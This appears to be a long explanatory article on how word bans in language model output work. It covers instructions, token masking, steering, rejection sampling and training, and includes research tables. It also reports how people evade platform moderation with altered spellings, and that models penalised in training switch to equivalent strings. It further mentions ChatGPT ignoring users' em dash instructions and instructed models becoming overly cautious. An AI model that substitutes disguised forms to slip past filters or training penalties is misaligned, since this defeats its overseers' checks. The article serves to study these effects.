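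To detect a concept inside the model, they trained linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity $h$ at one layer and computes

$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the result is close to 1 for texts about the concept and close to 0 for similar texts without it. The probes correctly classified about 78% to 83% of examples that were not in the training data, depending on which token positions the researchers used.

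They also measured how similar the model's finished text was in meaning to the concept, and how often it contained the concept's name. The probe scores below are averages over all token positions at layer 1, the layer where this average showed the largest effect of the ban.

| Addition to the task | Probe score | Similarity to the concept | Texts naming the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.275 | 10.0% |
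| "Include white bear" | 0.76 | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| "Do not mention white bear" | 0.79 | 0.284 | 0% |
| Ban on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" | 0.66 | 0.282 | 0% |
| "Do not mention flowers" | not reported | 0.299 | 12.3% |

The probes clearly detected the forbidden concept. This is not very surprising, because the prompt names or describes the concept, and an average over all positions presumably includes the prompt. The results were similar for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which the researchers tested only with the descriptive ban.

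In matched comparisons, the direct ban raised the finished text's similarity to the concept by only 0.012, about a tenth of the increase from asking for the concept. A ban on something unrelated raised it more. So the study gives little reason to think that naming a word in a ban makes the text closer to that word's meaning.

The 0% in the last column may also be too low, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded texts that named the concept from their analysis of the two bans. Their results cover only 375 and 380 of 408 texts. If all the missing texts named the concept, the rates would be about 8% and 7%, not far below the 10% without any ban.

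Ramnauth and Scassellati say they did not consistently find the strong form of the effect, in which banning a concept makes it more detectable than asking the model to include it. In most layers they report, the request produced the higher score. They did find that models told to avoid a topic could still write about related ones. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care.

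### ChatGPT and the em dash

The em dash became a public test of whether ChatGPT follows such instructions. Users complained that the chatbot kept using the dash after they told it to stop. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT previously just ignored the instruction.

On 12 November 2025, OpenAI announced a model that was "better at following your instructions" (*GPT‑5.1*, 2025). In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo conceded that ChatGPT might previously have used em dashes even when a user's custom instructions, which are preferences that apply to every conversation, told it not to. Simo promised that custom instructions would now hold over several turns.

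Two days after the release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if custom instructions forbid em dashes. In a Threads post, the company said only that ChatGPT was now better at avoiding them, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*. The post included an apology for ruining the em dash, written by ChatGPT and containing an em dash. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that users replied to Altman with examples of dashes that had appeared despite the instruction.

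The change applied only to users who had set such a preference. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*, a request typed into the chat might still fail. Neither Altman's post nor the one on Threads included a compliance rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports results for two other models that were told not to use em dashes, headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words, and DeepSeek V3 produced 1.57. The instruction removed the other formatting completely.

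The paper attributes the remaining dashes to a tendency from preference training that overrides the instruction. The dashes may also persist for a simpler reason, which is that a model can use one at almost every clause boundary, so even a small remaining probability produces several in a long text. It has far fewer opportunities to start a list. The same instruction can work perfectly for one habit and only partly for another.

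### Instructions, blocking and steering in Taboo

The Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues, from July 2026, compares instructions with other kinds of ban on the same task. The researchers copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game and had Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b describe each target word in at most 30 words. The instruction listed the forbidden words and banned any word with the same root. It didn't forbid the target word, but using it still counted as breaking the rules.

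The researchers also tried steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. They first had Gemma process the sentence "The forbidden word is" in Italian, followed by one of the forbidden words. A sparse autoencoder split the activity at layer 29 of 34 into features, and the researchers chose the feature that responded most strongly to the word. They did this for every forbidden word on a card and averaged the directions $d$ that belong to these features. At each step of the description, they changed the activity $h$ to

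$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push, here away from the forbidden concepts. Multiplying by the length of $h$ keeps the push in proportion to the activity. The prompt did not mention the forbidden words, so any effect on them came from steering alone.

The percentages of descriptions that followed all the rules were:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
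|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Fixed mask | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

gpt-oss-20b followed the instruction much better with reasoning. Without it, 16.0% of the descriptions contained a forbidden word verbatim, and another 8.7% contained only a related form. With reasoning, these fell to 1.0% and 0.5%, perhaps because the model could compare a draft with the list before answering. The reasoning could take up to 2,048 tokens for a 30-word description, and for 1% of the cards the model used them all without producing a description.

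With reasoning, the instruction beat both blocking methods because the model gave away the target word less often. Under the mask, gpt-oss-20b gave it away in 7.7% of descriptions with reasoning and 17.5% without, compared with 2.1% and 3.1% under the instruction. The list of forbidden words may have led the model to treat the task as a game of Taboo and follow the game's other rules too.

Steering was much less effective, and Gemma still used a forbidden word verbatim in 31.4% of its descriptions. Candussio and colleagues point out that a feature can represent a concept clearly yet have little influence on what the model writes. Steering also made 44.83% of the descriptions drift into another language, possibly because some of the chosen features represented Italian as well as the forbidden word, so pushing away from them pushed the model out of Italian.

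### How much of the meaning people could recover

To test whether the descriptions still conveyed what they described, the researchers had eight people guess the targets from them. They used 80 cards, each with descriptions from two methods, and showed these to two different people. For other cards, the participants wrote or spoke descriptions for one another.

| Description | Targets guessed correctly |
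|---|---|
| Model with an instruction | 23.4% |
| Model with steering | 31.0% |
| Model with words blocked during generation | 38.1% |
| Person, with time to think | 85% |
| Person, spontaneously | 95% |

A Taboo card forbids the words that would help most in describing the target, yet people still got the idea across almost every time. Only 82.1% of the spontaneous descriptions avoided both the forbidden words and their related forms, compared with 97.5% of the deliberate ones. The deliberate descriptions still conveyed 85% of the targets, so losing a few words, even the most useful ones, doesn't necessarily stop a speaker from expressing an idea.

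The models' lower scores are at least partly due to bad descriptions. The researchers classed 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate, meaning nonsensical or unrelated to the target. With words blocked, Gemma described *semolino* (semolina) as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. For *falegname* (carpenter), gpt-oss-20b described the craft of woodworking. People guessed only from descriptions written under a ban, so their results can't show how much the bans contributed.

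When Gemma guessed the target from its own descriptions, the target's first token was among its ten most likely guesses in 24.7% of cases without a ban and 11.3% with the instruction. The blocking methods fell in between. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instructed model becomes overly cautious and gives too little information, while blocking pushes it towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases. If so, an instruction removes some of the meaning along with the words, which would suit a censor but not an editor who only wants to avoid a cliché. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, however, the instruction did not lower the figure, which was 17.5% without a ban and 18.6% with the instruction.

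The gap between 38.1% and 23.4% in the human results is also uncertain. The percentages correspond to about 24 of 63 descriptions with words blocked and 15 of 64 with an instruction. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large around 7% of the time. Blocking left the target word in more descriptions, and those are easy to guess from. The researchers don't report removing them before the human test, so these descriptions may account for part of blocking's advantage.

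Eight people are too few to even out differences in skill at the game, and the study covers only Italian. Italian words have many inflected forms, so a rule against related forms may be harder to follow in Italian than in English. The 30-word limit also left the models little room to work around a banned word.

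## What filtering and training can each guarantee

A model is guaranteed never to produce a forbidden word only if every text containing that word has a probability of exactly zero. Finding no forbidden word in a thousand texts doesn't prove this. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows which methods can provide the guarantee and how much each one changes the rest of the model's output.

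### The ideal filtered distribution

Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes the whole text $y$, and let $b(y)$ be 1 if the text obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal filtered distribution $g(y)$ is proportional to $a(y)b(y)$:

$$g(y) = \frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{Z} \qquad Z = \sum_{y} a(y)\,b(y)$$

$Z$ is the probability that a text from the original model obeys the rule. The formula removes all violations and divides the probability of every other text by $Z$, so the permitted texts keep their relative probabilities. If the original model is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa, and both sentences are permitted, the ratio is still 100.

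A small example shows how the methods differ. A model writes two words, and a rule forbids "bad". The first word is A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. After A, the model writes "bad" with a probability of 0.9 and "good" with a probability of 0.1. After B, it always writes "good".

| Text | Original model | Ideal | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A good | 0.05 | 1/11 | 1/2 |
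| B good | 0.50 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

The two permitted texts have a total probability of 0.55. Dividing each text's probability by 0.55 gives the ideal distribution, in which "B good" is still ten times as likely as "A good".

This distribution is ideal in that it stays as close as possible to the original model while never breaking the rule, but it may not be what the person who wrote the rule wants. Texts that begin with A become rarer because A usually leads to the forbidden word. Similarly, a ban on "malaria" would leave fewer texts about mosquitoes. An editor might prefer the model to keep writing about mosquitoes and use another word.

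### Why masking changes the balance

With "bad" masked, the model can only write "good" after A. It still chooses A half the time, so "A good" and "B good" now each have a probability of 1/2. The model never writes "bad", provided that the mask covers every token sequence that spells the word. Backtracking gives the same result here, because the program deletes "bad" but keeps A.

At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by their sum. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives that the probability of a whole text is therefore divided by the product of these sums. The probability of "A good" rises from 0.05 to 0.5 (0.05 divided by 0.1), while that of "B good" stays at 0.5 (0.5 divided by 1). Masking most favors the texts in which the model was most likely to break the rule. For example, a model with "malaria" masked writes openings like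 Kim and colleagues' "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" as often as before, but then has to end them differently.

To match the ideal, the program would have to take later words into account from the start. If $V$ is the probability that the original model finishes a text without breaking the rule, the correct probability of the next token $x$ after the text so far, $u$, is

$$g(x \mid u) = a(x \mid u)\,\frac{V(ux)}{V(u)}$$

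In the example, $V$ is 0.55 at the start and 0.1 after A, so the model should begin with A with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.55, or 1/11. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the same condition for exact filtering. Calculating $V$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about $10^{94}$ continuations.

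Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, tested whether the difference matters in practice. They banned the same list of slurs and profanities from Llama 3 8B's output both by masking and by a method that approximates the ideal. The second method starts with a complete text from the model and estimates which words would fit at each position, given the rest. It then draws versions without the banned words and chooses among them with weights that correct for the approximation. An automated classifier scored the model's continuations of prompts from a standard collection.

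| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | The same, toxic prompts only | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 14.3% | 38.3% | 14.45 |
| Masking | 12.5% | 32.4% | 14.50 |
| Approximation of the ideal | 11.0% | 28.0% | 14.50 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing. Both methods kept the listed words out and reduced fluency by the same small amount, but the approximation of the ideal reduced toxicity almost twice as much. This fits the theory that a masked model still begins hostile sentences and finishes them with words that aren't on the list.

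Even so, masking is widespread. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, as far as they know, the main open-source programs and OpenAI's API enforce output formats this way. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking generally improves a model's final answers, because it moves probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. Masking can't make any permitted text less likely, since it only divides probabilities by one or less. In the example, "B good" stays at 0.5 and "A good" receives all the probability that "A bad" loses. A developer who needs a single valid answer may not mind this, but someone who generates thousands of texts will get a different mix from the one the model would have written.

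### Why training never reaches zero

A trained model's logits are finite, so the softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Fine-tuning can therefore make "bad" extremely unlikely but never impossible, whether the developer uses filtered examples or DPO. Instructions have the same limit, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out. A sampling filter such as min-p can remove a word that training has made rare, but not in contexts where it is still among the most likely.

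Training can, however, change the words that come before the forbidden one, which masking can't do. If a developer samples many texts from the model in the example and deletes every "A bad" text, only one in eleven of those left begins with A. A model fine-tuned on the remaining texts learns to choose A less often.

A small remaining probability of violation matters more when the model writes more texts. At one violation per million answers, a billion answers would contain about a thousand violations. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains why such rare failures are hard to train away. In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts and training adjusts their probabilities according to a reward. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the model writes it,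 which happens less often as training succeeds.

In one experiment, DistilGPT2, a very small model, had to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. With so few tokens, the researchers could calculate the exact probability that an output contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly any further. The researchers' method trains a second model to find bad outputs and makes the first model less likely to produce them. It reduced the probability of a listed word much further, though not to zero, with nearly the same average reward.

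A reward for obeying the rule doesn't determine which permitted texts the model should write. In the example, a model that always writes "B good" would earn the full reward. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines the case where the reward is 1 for a permitted text and 0 for a violation. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible model's probabilities are found by multiplying the original probability of every permitted text by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. The permitted texts keep their relative proportions, and violations become rarer as $\beta$ falls. In the example, "A bad" would appear once in about 180 texts at $\beta = 0.2$ and once in about 27,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model's distribution approaches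 the ideal filtered distribution.

Because real models can't represent every distribution, a low $\beta$ can do damage. Dymetman compares two imperfect models in an example with five possible texts, three of them permitted. One model produces permitted text 93% of the time, and only 7% of its probability is in the wrong place. The other produces permitted text 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one text that should ideally get 36%. When $\beta$ is low enough, the repetitive model scores better on the training objective because it breaks the rule less often.

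### Rejection sampling and the length of the text

Rejection sampling means generating whole texts until one obeys the rule, which is what happens when an output filter makes the model start again after every violation. In the example, 55% of tries succeed, so a permitted text takes 1.8 tries on average. Among the accepted texts, 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, are "A good". Rejection sampling therefore provides both the guarantee and the ideal distribution.

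Each new try must start from the beginning with the same prompt. Keeping the opening A would give the same result as masking, and adding a warning about the forbidden word would change the distribution that the new tries come from. The guarantee also covers only what $b$ can detect, so a misspelling could still pass.

The drawback is speed. The share of tries that succeed, the acceptance rate, falls quickly as texts get longer. If each token has an independent probability $q$ of causing a violation, a text of $n$ tokens takes $1/(1-q)^n$ tries on average:

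| Chance of a violation per token | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.1 tries | 1.6 tries |
| 0.001 | 2.7 tries | 149 tries |
| 0.01 | about 23,000 tries | about $7 \times 10^{21}$ tries |

The program can save time by abandoning a try at the first violation. For a 5,000-token text with a 0.001 chance of a violation at each token, this cuts the average number of tokens generated from about 744,000 to 148,000, which is still 30 times the length of the text. In practice, violations aren't independent. With "malaria" on the list, a question about mosquitoes might need thousands of tries and a question about potatoes only one.

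Like backtracking, rejection sampling therefore takes little extra compute for rare slurs, but far too much for a long list of the model's favourite phrases. If training first makes the forbidden phrases 90% rarer, as FTPO did in some tests, the chance per token falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and a text of 1,000 tokens takes 2.7 tries on average instead of 23,000.

### Why no method works for every rule

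Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, a model can't in general sample from the ideal distribution directly, one token at a time, which would be simpler. Most computer scientists accept that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. It means that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but can't quickly find out whether a solution exists. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

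Their Theorem 1 is that, if P ≠ NP, there is a model $a$ and a rule $b$, both quick to compute, for which no quick token-by-token model has the distribution $g$. All standard language models are quick in this sense.

The proof uses a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution. One such puzzle asks for values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ that make two statements true:

- $x_1$ is true, $x_2$ is false or $x_3$ is true.
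- $x_1$ is false or $x_3$ is false.

"True, true, false" is a solution, and "false, true, false" isn't. The rule rejects every text with a wrong solution, which is easy to check.

Every text in the ideal distribution contains a correct solution, so the model must never begin a text with an unsolvable puzzle. If a fast model could do this, anyone could test a puzzle quickly by calculating the probability that the model would write it. A probability of zero would mean that the puzzle has no solution. But if P ≠ NP, no fast test for this exists.

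The theorem shows that some combinations of model and rule are impossible, but it does not show this for every word ban. Kim and colleagues have not proved it for the ban on "bad". They say they know of no exact method for ordinary language models and doubt that one exists. A standard algorithm can build a word ban exactly into older models that predict each word from the last few. The two-word example also has an exact solution, a model that begins with A with probability 1/11 and then always writes "good".

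### Combining training with rejection

Kim and colleagues' own method, GUARD, first trains a model $a'$ to come close to the ideal and then applies rejection sampling to its output. Suppose that, after training, the model in the example begins with A with probability 0.1 and, after A, writes "bad" with probability 0.1. It breaks the rule in 1% of texts, so rejection sampling accepts the other 99%. "A good" has a probability of 0.09 and "B good" 0.9, and dividing both by 0.99 gives 1/11 and 10/11, which are exactly the ideal probabilities.

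Training won't usually get the balance among permitted texts exactly right, and rejection can't correct that. Theorem 2 relates this error to the acceptance rate. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two are identical. If $g'$ is the distribution after rejection and $AR$ the acceptance rate, then

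$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a') = \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g') - \log AR$$

The left side is the trained model's distance from the ideal. On the right are the distance that remains after rejection and a term for wasted tries, which is zero when the filter accepts everything. The equation is easy to check on the example:

| Model that supplies the tries | Acceptance rate | Wasted tries, $-\log AR$ | Remaining distance from the ideal | Sum |
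|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 0.598 | 0 | 0.598 |
| Trained, A at 0.1, then "bad" at 0.1 | 99% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Trained, A at 0.3, then "bad" at 0.1 | 97% | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.139 |
| Masked | 100% | 0 | 0.389 | 0.389 |

Since neither term can be negative, a trained model that is close to the ideal must have both a high acceptance rate and an accurate mix of texts. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't guarantee an accurate mix, as the masked model shows. Swapping $g$ and $a'$ makes the divergence infinite for any model that can still break the rule, so developers can't use the swapped version as a training target.

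### What the experiment found

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on rules that require a string instead of forbidding one. In the main test, Google's Gemma 2B wrote 30-token texts without a prompt, and each text had to contain "amazing". The original model included the word in 0.23% of its texts.

The model was first fine-tuned on texts it had written after the prompt "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'". It then generated texts without the prompt, and those that contained the word were used to update its weights. A text had a stronger effect if the model produced it less often than the ideal distribution would. After training on 800,000 samples, the acceptance rate was 41.6%, so a valid text took 2.4 tries on average instead of 435. Counting only generated texts, the training saves as many as it used after about 1,850 valid outputs.

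The remaining distance from the ideal was 0.633, which means that the ideal makes its texts 1.9 times as likely as GUARD does, by a geometric average. Kim and colleagues call this distortion minimal, which seems generous, but a cruder method did far worse. It let the model write freely for 29 tokens and forced "amazing" as the last token if the word hadn't appeared. Every text contained the word, but the distance from the ideal was 6.06.

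They also tried combining the prompt with rejection, without any training. Many more texts passed than with the original model, but the texts were more alike. Their score for shared five-word sequences was 0.156, compared with 0.040 for GUARD and 0.032 for the ideal. The word also tended to come near the beginning. An instruction can therefore make rejection faster but narrow what the model writes. The effects were similar in a second test, where stories with a sad opening had to end happily according to a classifier. GUARD raised the acceptance rate in that test from 0.5% to 30.6%.

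These tests don't show much about how useful GUARD would be for an ordinary word ban. A rule that forbade "amazing" would accept 99.77% of the original model's texts, so rejection sampling would need no training. GUARD would be more useful for long texts or long blocklists, which the researchers didn't test.

### Faster and more accurate samplers

Researchers have since looked for ways to waste fewer tries without training a new model for each rule. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies rejection to single tokens. The program draws a token, checks it, and, if it breaks the rule, removes it from the candidates and draws again. The result has the same distribution as masking, but the program usually checks only a few tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. On a task with complicated text patterns,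 this took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 for masking. The method would speed up a simple blocklist much less, because a program can prepare a blocklist's mask in advance.

To correct the balance, the program writes several texts in parallel and weights each one based on an estimate of how much probability the rule left at each step. In the two-word example, a text that begins with A would get a weight of 0.1 and one that begins with B a weight of 1, matching the ideal ratio of 1 to 10. The correction is incomplete with only a few texts. If the program wrote five and chose one according to these weights, "A good" would come up 14% of the time, compared with 9% under the ideal and 50% under masking.

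Lipkin and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, none of them a word ban. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the times are seconds per example:

| Task | No rule | Masking distribution | Weighted, five texts | Time, masking distribution | Time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 5.33 |
| Structured data (JSON) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 3.78 | 10.51 |
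| Planning goals | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 2.62 |
| Molecules | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
| Text patterns | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The weights did not improve results in the last two tasks, where the program never allowed a token that would leave the text without a valid ending. Word bans are similar, because a text that has avoided the word so far can nearly always continue without it. Weighting might therefore help little with them too, although Ahmed and colleagues found less toxicity with a better approximation of the ideal.

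To choose tokens better, Dang and colleagues train a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model, and use it to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a permitted text. Their sampler needs significantly fewer parallel texts to approach the ideal.

All these methods are approximate. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stays exact, like rejection sampling, but uses information from earlier tries. At each position in a try, the program records every next token that would break the rule and subtracts the probability of those continuations from later tries. In the two-word example, the program records "A bad" the first time it generates a text beginning with A. From then on, it begins with A with probability 1/11 and never fails again.

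In one test, a model had to produce 100 valid XML files. The new method needed 440 tries, whereas ordinary rejection sampling didn't finish within 2,000. When the model wrote database queries, the new method took 1.11 tries per query, compared with 2.06 for ordinary rejection sampling. The new method got 57.8% of the queries right, compared with 52.5% for masking.

The method works best when a program needs many outputs from one prompt and most violations share the same few openings. Parys and colleagues say it works poorly when violations are spread over many unlikely openings. In ordinary prose, a forbidden word can follow countless openings, and a chatbot usually writes only one answer to each prompt, so most of the openings the method records would never come up again.

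## How the same meaning returns in other words

A word-level rule removes a surface form, the exact string of characters in which something is said. Most meanings have several surface forms, so a meaning can return in another one. The word *pyjamas* shows the main kinds of variation:

| Kind of variation | Another way to refer to pyjamas |
|---|---|
| Inflection | *pyjama*, as in "pyjama party" |
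| Synonym | *nightclothes* |
| Description | "what you wear to bed" |
| Respelling | *pajamas*, the American form |
| Another language | German *Schlafanzug* |

People use all of these every day, even when no word is banned. They aren't perfect equivalents, since *nightclothes* also covers nightgowns, but in a given sentence a reader will usually understand the same thing. As the Taboo players showed, people can get most ideas across without the most useful words.

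Researchers even use word bans to produce paraphrases. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a program translates a sentence, forbids some of the words in the result and translates the sentence again. If the first translation is "He dodged the ball" and the program forbids *dodge*, the second might be "He avoided the ball". *ParaBank* (2019) describes a way to apply such constraints to hundreds of millions of sentences to build a collection of paraphrases.

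### How much of a meaning a ban removes

Suppose a model has three expressions for one meaning and uses them with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. The remaining 0.05 goes to answers that mean something else. If a rule forbids the first expression, the system scales up the other probabilities in proportion, as in the ideal filtered distribution. These add up to 0.40, so it divides each by 0.40. If the rule also forbids the second expression, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.15, so it divides each by 0.15 instead.

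| | No ban | First expression banned | First two banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expression | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Second expression | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Third expression | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| Other meanings | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Chance that the meaning appears | 95% | 87.5% | 66.7% |

The first ban eliminates an expression that the model used in 60% of its answers, yet the meaning becomes only 7.5 percentage points rarer. In general, if the meaning has a probability of $M$ and the banned expressions account for $b$ of it, the probability after the ban is

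$$M' = \frac{M - b}{1 - b}$$

Masking may not make the meaning any less common. If all three expressions begin with the same words, masking affects only which of the three endings the model produces, and the meaning still appears in 95% of answers.

An output filter that withholds the answer, instead of having the model try again, blocks the 60% of answers that contain the first expression. The meaning then reaches the user only in the 35% of cases where the answer contains one of the other expressions, compared with 87.5% when the model tries again, but most users get no answer.

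### When people write around a ban

The calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the ban. After a ban, the model's probability goes to the remaining answers, including ones that mean something else. But a person who wants to express the banned word's meaning would switch to the second expression, so the meaning would appear as often as before. People can also agree on new expressions that aren't on any list yet.

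Instagram banned searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that the community adopted misspelled variants of the restricted tags. Posts with these variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

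According to the summary's full headline, banning words also "makes it worse", but this comparison can't show that. People who were already more unwell may have been the most likely to follow the community to its new tags. If so, the ban would have separated them from other users without making their posts any darker. There is much stronger evidence that the community kept using recognisable tags despite the ban.

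In a later paper, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied over two million Instagram posts from a community of this kind and found that variation in spelling became more frequent over time. They point out that distinctive language also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Some of the new spellings may therefore have spread as a sign of membership, and users might keep them even if the platform lifted the ban.

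Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing anyone who selects one links to organisations that offer help. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. Both ideas rely on people continuing to use the familiar tag, and a ban gives them a reason to stop using it.

More recent research concerns algospeak, words that people change or invent so that a platform's moderation software won't detect them. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*. The creators tried to predict how the software would treat their videos, and chose spellings that would get past it but that their audience could still find. They mostly wanted to avoid restrictions they saw as unjustified, and complained that moderation ignored context, seemed random, made mistakes and was biased against marginalised communities.

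The words that users disguise are often harmless. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) gives "lesbian" and "dead" as examples of words that some people are afraid to write, and "le$bean" as a replacement for "lesbian". Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, found that disguising words in this way, known as algospeak, helped creators avoid penalties but often got in the way of making good videos.

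Nobody outside the company can check how many of these fears are justified. *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (University of Illinois, 2024) notes that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation. Interviews can therefore show what people believe about the blocklist, but not what is on it. The study found that people from all backgrounds censored their own language, but those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups.

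In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) looked for altered words in the captions of more than 200,000 Chinese videos that retell films. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also publish on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. In one caption, the second character of 精灵, "elf", had become the letter L. As the title indicates, creators respond to moderation as they perceive it, so a secret blocklist can discourage words it doesn't contain. *A New Semantic Artifact Based Framework for Studying and Documenting Algospeak* (2026) describes research that has also documented algospeak in Italian and Arabic.

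### When a model substitutes another form

A model can replace a banned word without any plan to get around the ban. Jon and colleagues measured how often this happened in translation from English to Czech, a language in which most nouns, adjectives and verbs have many forms. They compared three ways to enforce a ban:

- One program lowered the score of a forbidden word by a fixed penalty, much like a logit bias.
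- Another deleted partial translations from the beam when they contained a forbidden word, either always or only when the word's probability was below a set threshold.
- For the trained ban, the researchers added a list of forbidden words to the English sentences in the training data, so that the model learned to avoid whatever words the list contained.

In the first test, the model translated 50 sentences, then translated them again with the content words of its first version banned. The researchers scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with reference translations. There were up to 1,000 references for each sentence, so a good paraphrase had a fair chance of matching one. These are some of the results, using the versions of the first two methods that ban whole words:

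| Method | Banned words that still appeared | BLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100% | 46.5 |
| Moderate penalty | 73% | 46.0 |
| Strong penalty | 30% | 26.8 |
| Deletion with a threshold | 31% | 33.9 |
| Deletion in every case | 9% | 8.7 |
| Trained ban on all content words | 12% | 13.1 |

The model could replace about a quarter of the words with almost no loss in quality. When it had to replace nearly all of them, the translations became very poor. Paraphrase therefore starts to fail only when a rule forbids a large part of the relevant vocabulary.

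The second test banned only the words in the first translation that did not appear in a human translation of the same sentence. With the trained ban, 9% of the banned words still appeared in their exact form. When the researchers reduced the translations and the banned words to their dictionary forms, the figure rose to 34%. About a quarter of the banned words had therefore come back with a different ending or in another related form.

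One sentence in this test was about the lyrics of the rapper Mac Miller. The list contained eight words from the first translation, and every one of them returned in some form. Four had a different ending, one had a different spelling, and synonyms replaced the other three. For example:

| Banned Czech word | Word in the new translation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *depresi* ("depression") | *deprese* | Ending |
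| *diskusi* ("discussion") | *diskuzi* | Spelling |
| *pravé* ("real") | *skutečné* | Synonym |
| *upřímnou* ("frank") | *otevřenou* ("open") | Synonym |

The count by dictionary form excludes synonyms, so 34% understates how much of the banned meaning survived. In translation the user wants the meaning to survive, because the Czech sentence has to mean the same as the English one. A model writing a story can change the subject instead, so these percentages may not apply to open-ended writing.

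Training against a word can have a similar result. Skaf and colleagues found that models penalised in training for using certain strings switched to equivalent ones.

### Filters against copied text

Copied text looks like the best case for a string filter, because its exact wording matters most. Language models can memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them, which may infringe copyright or expose private information. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a filter built to prevent such copying.

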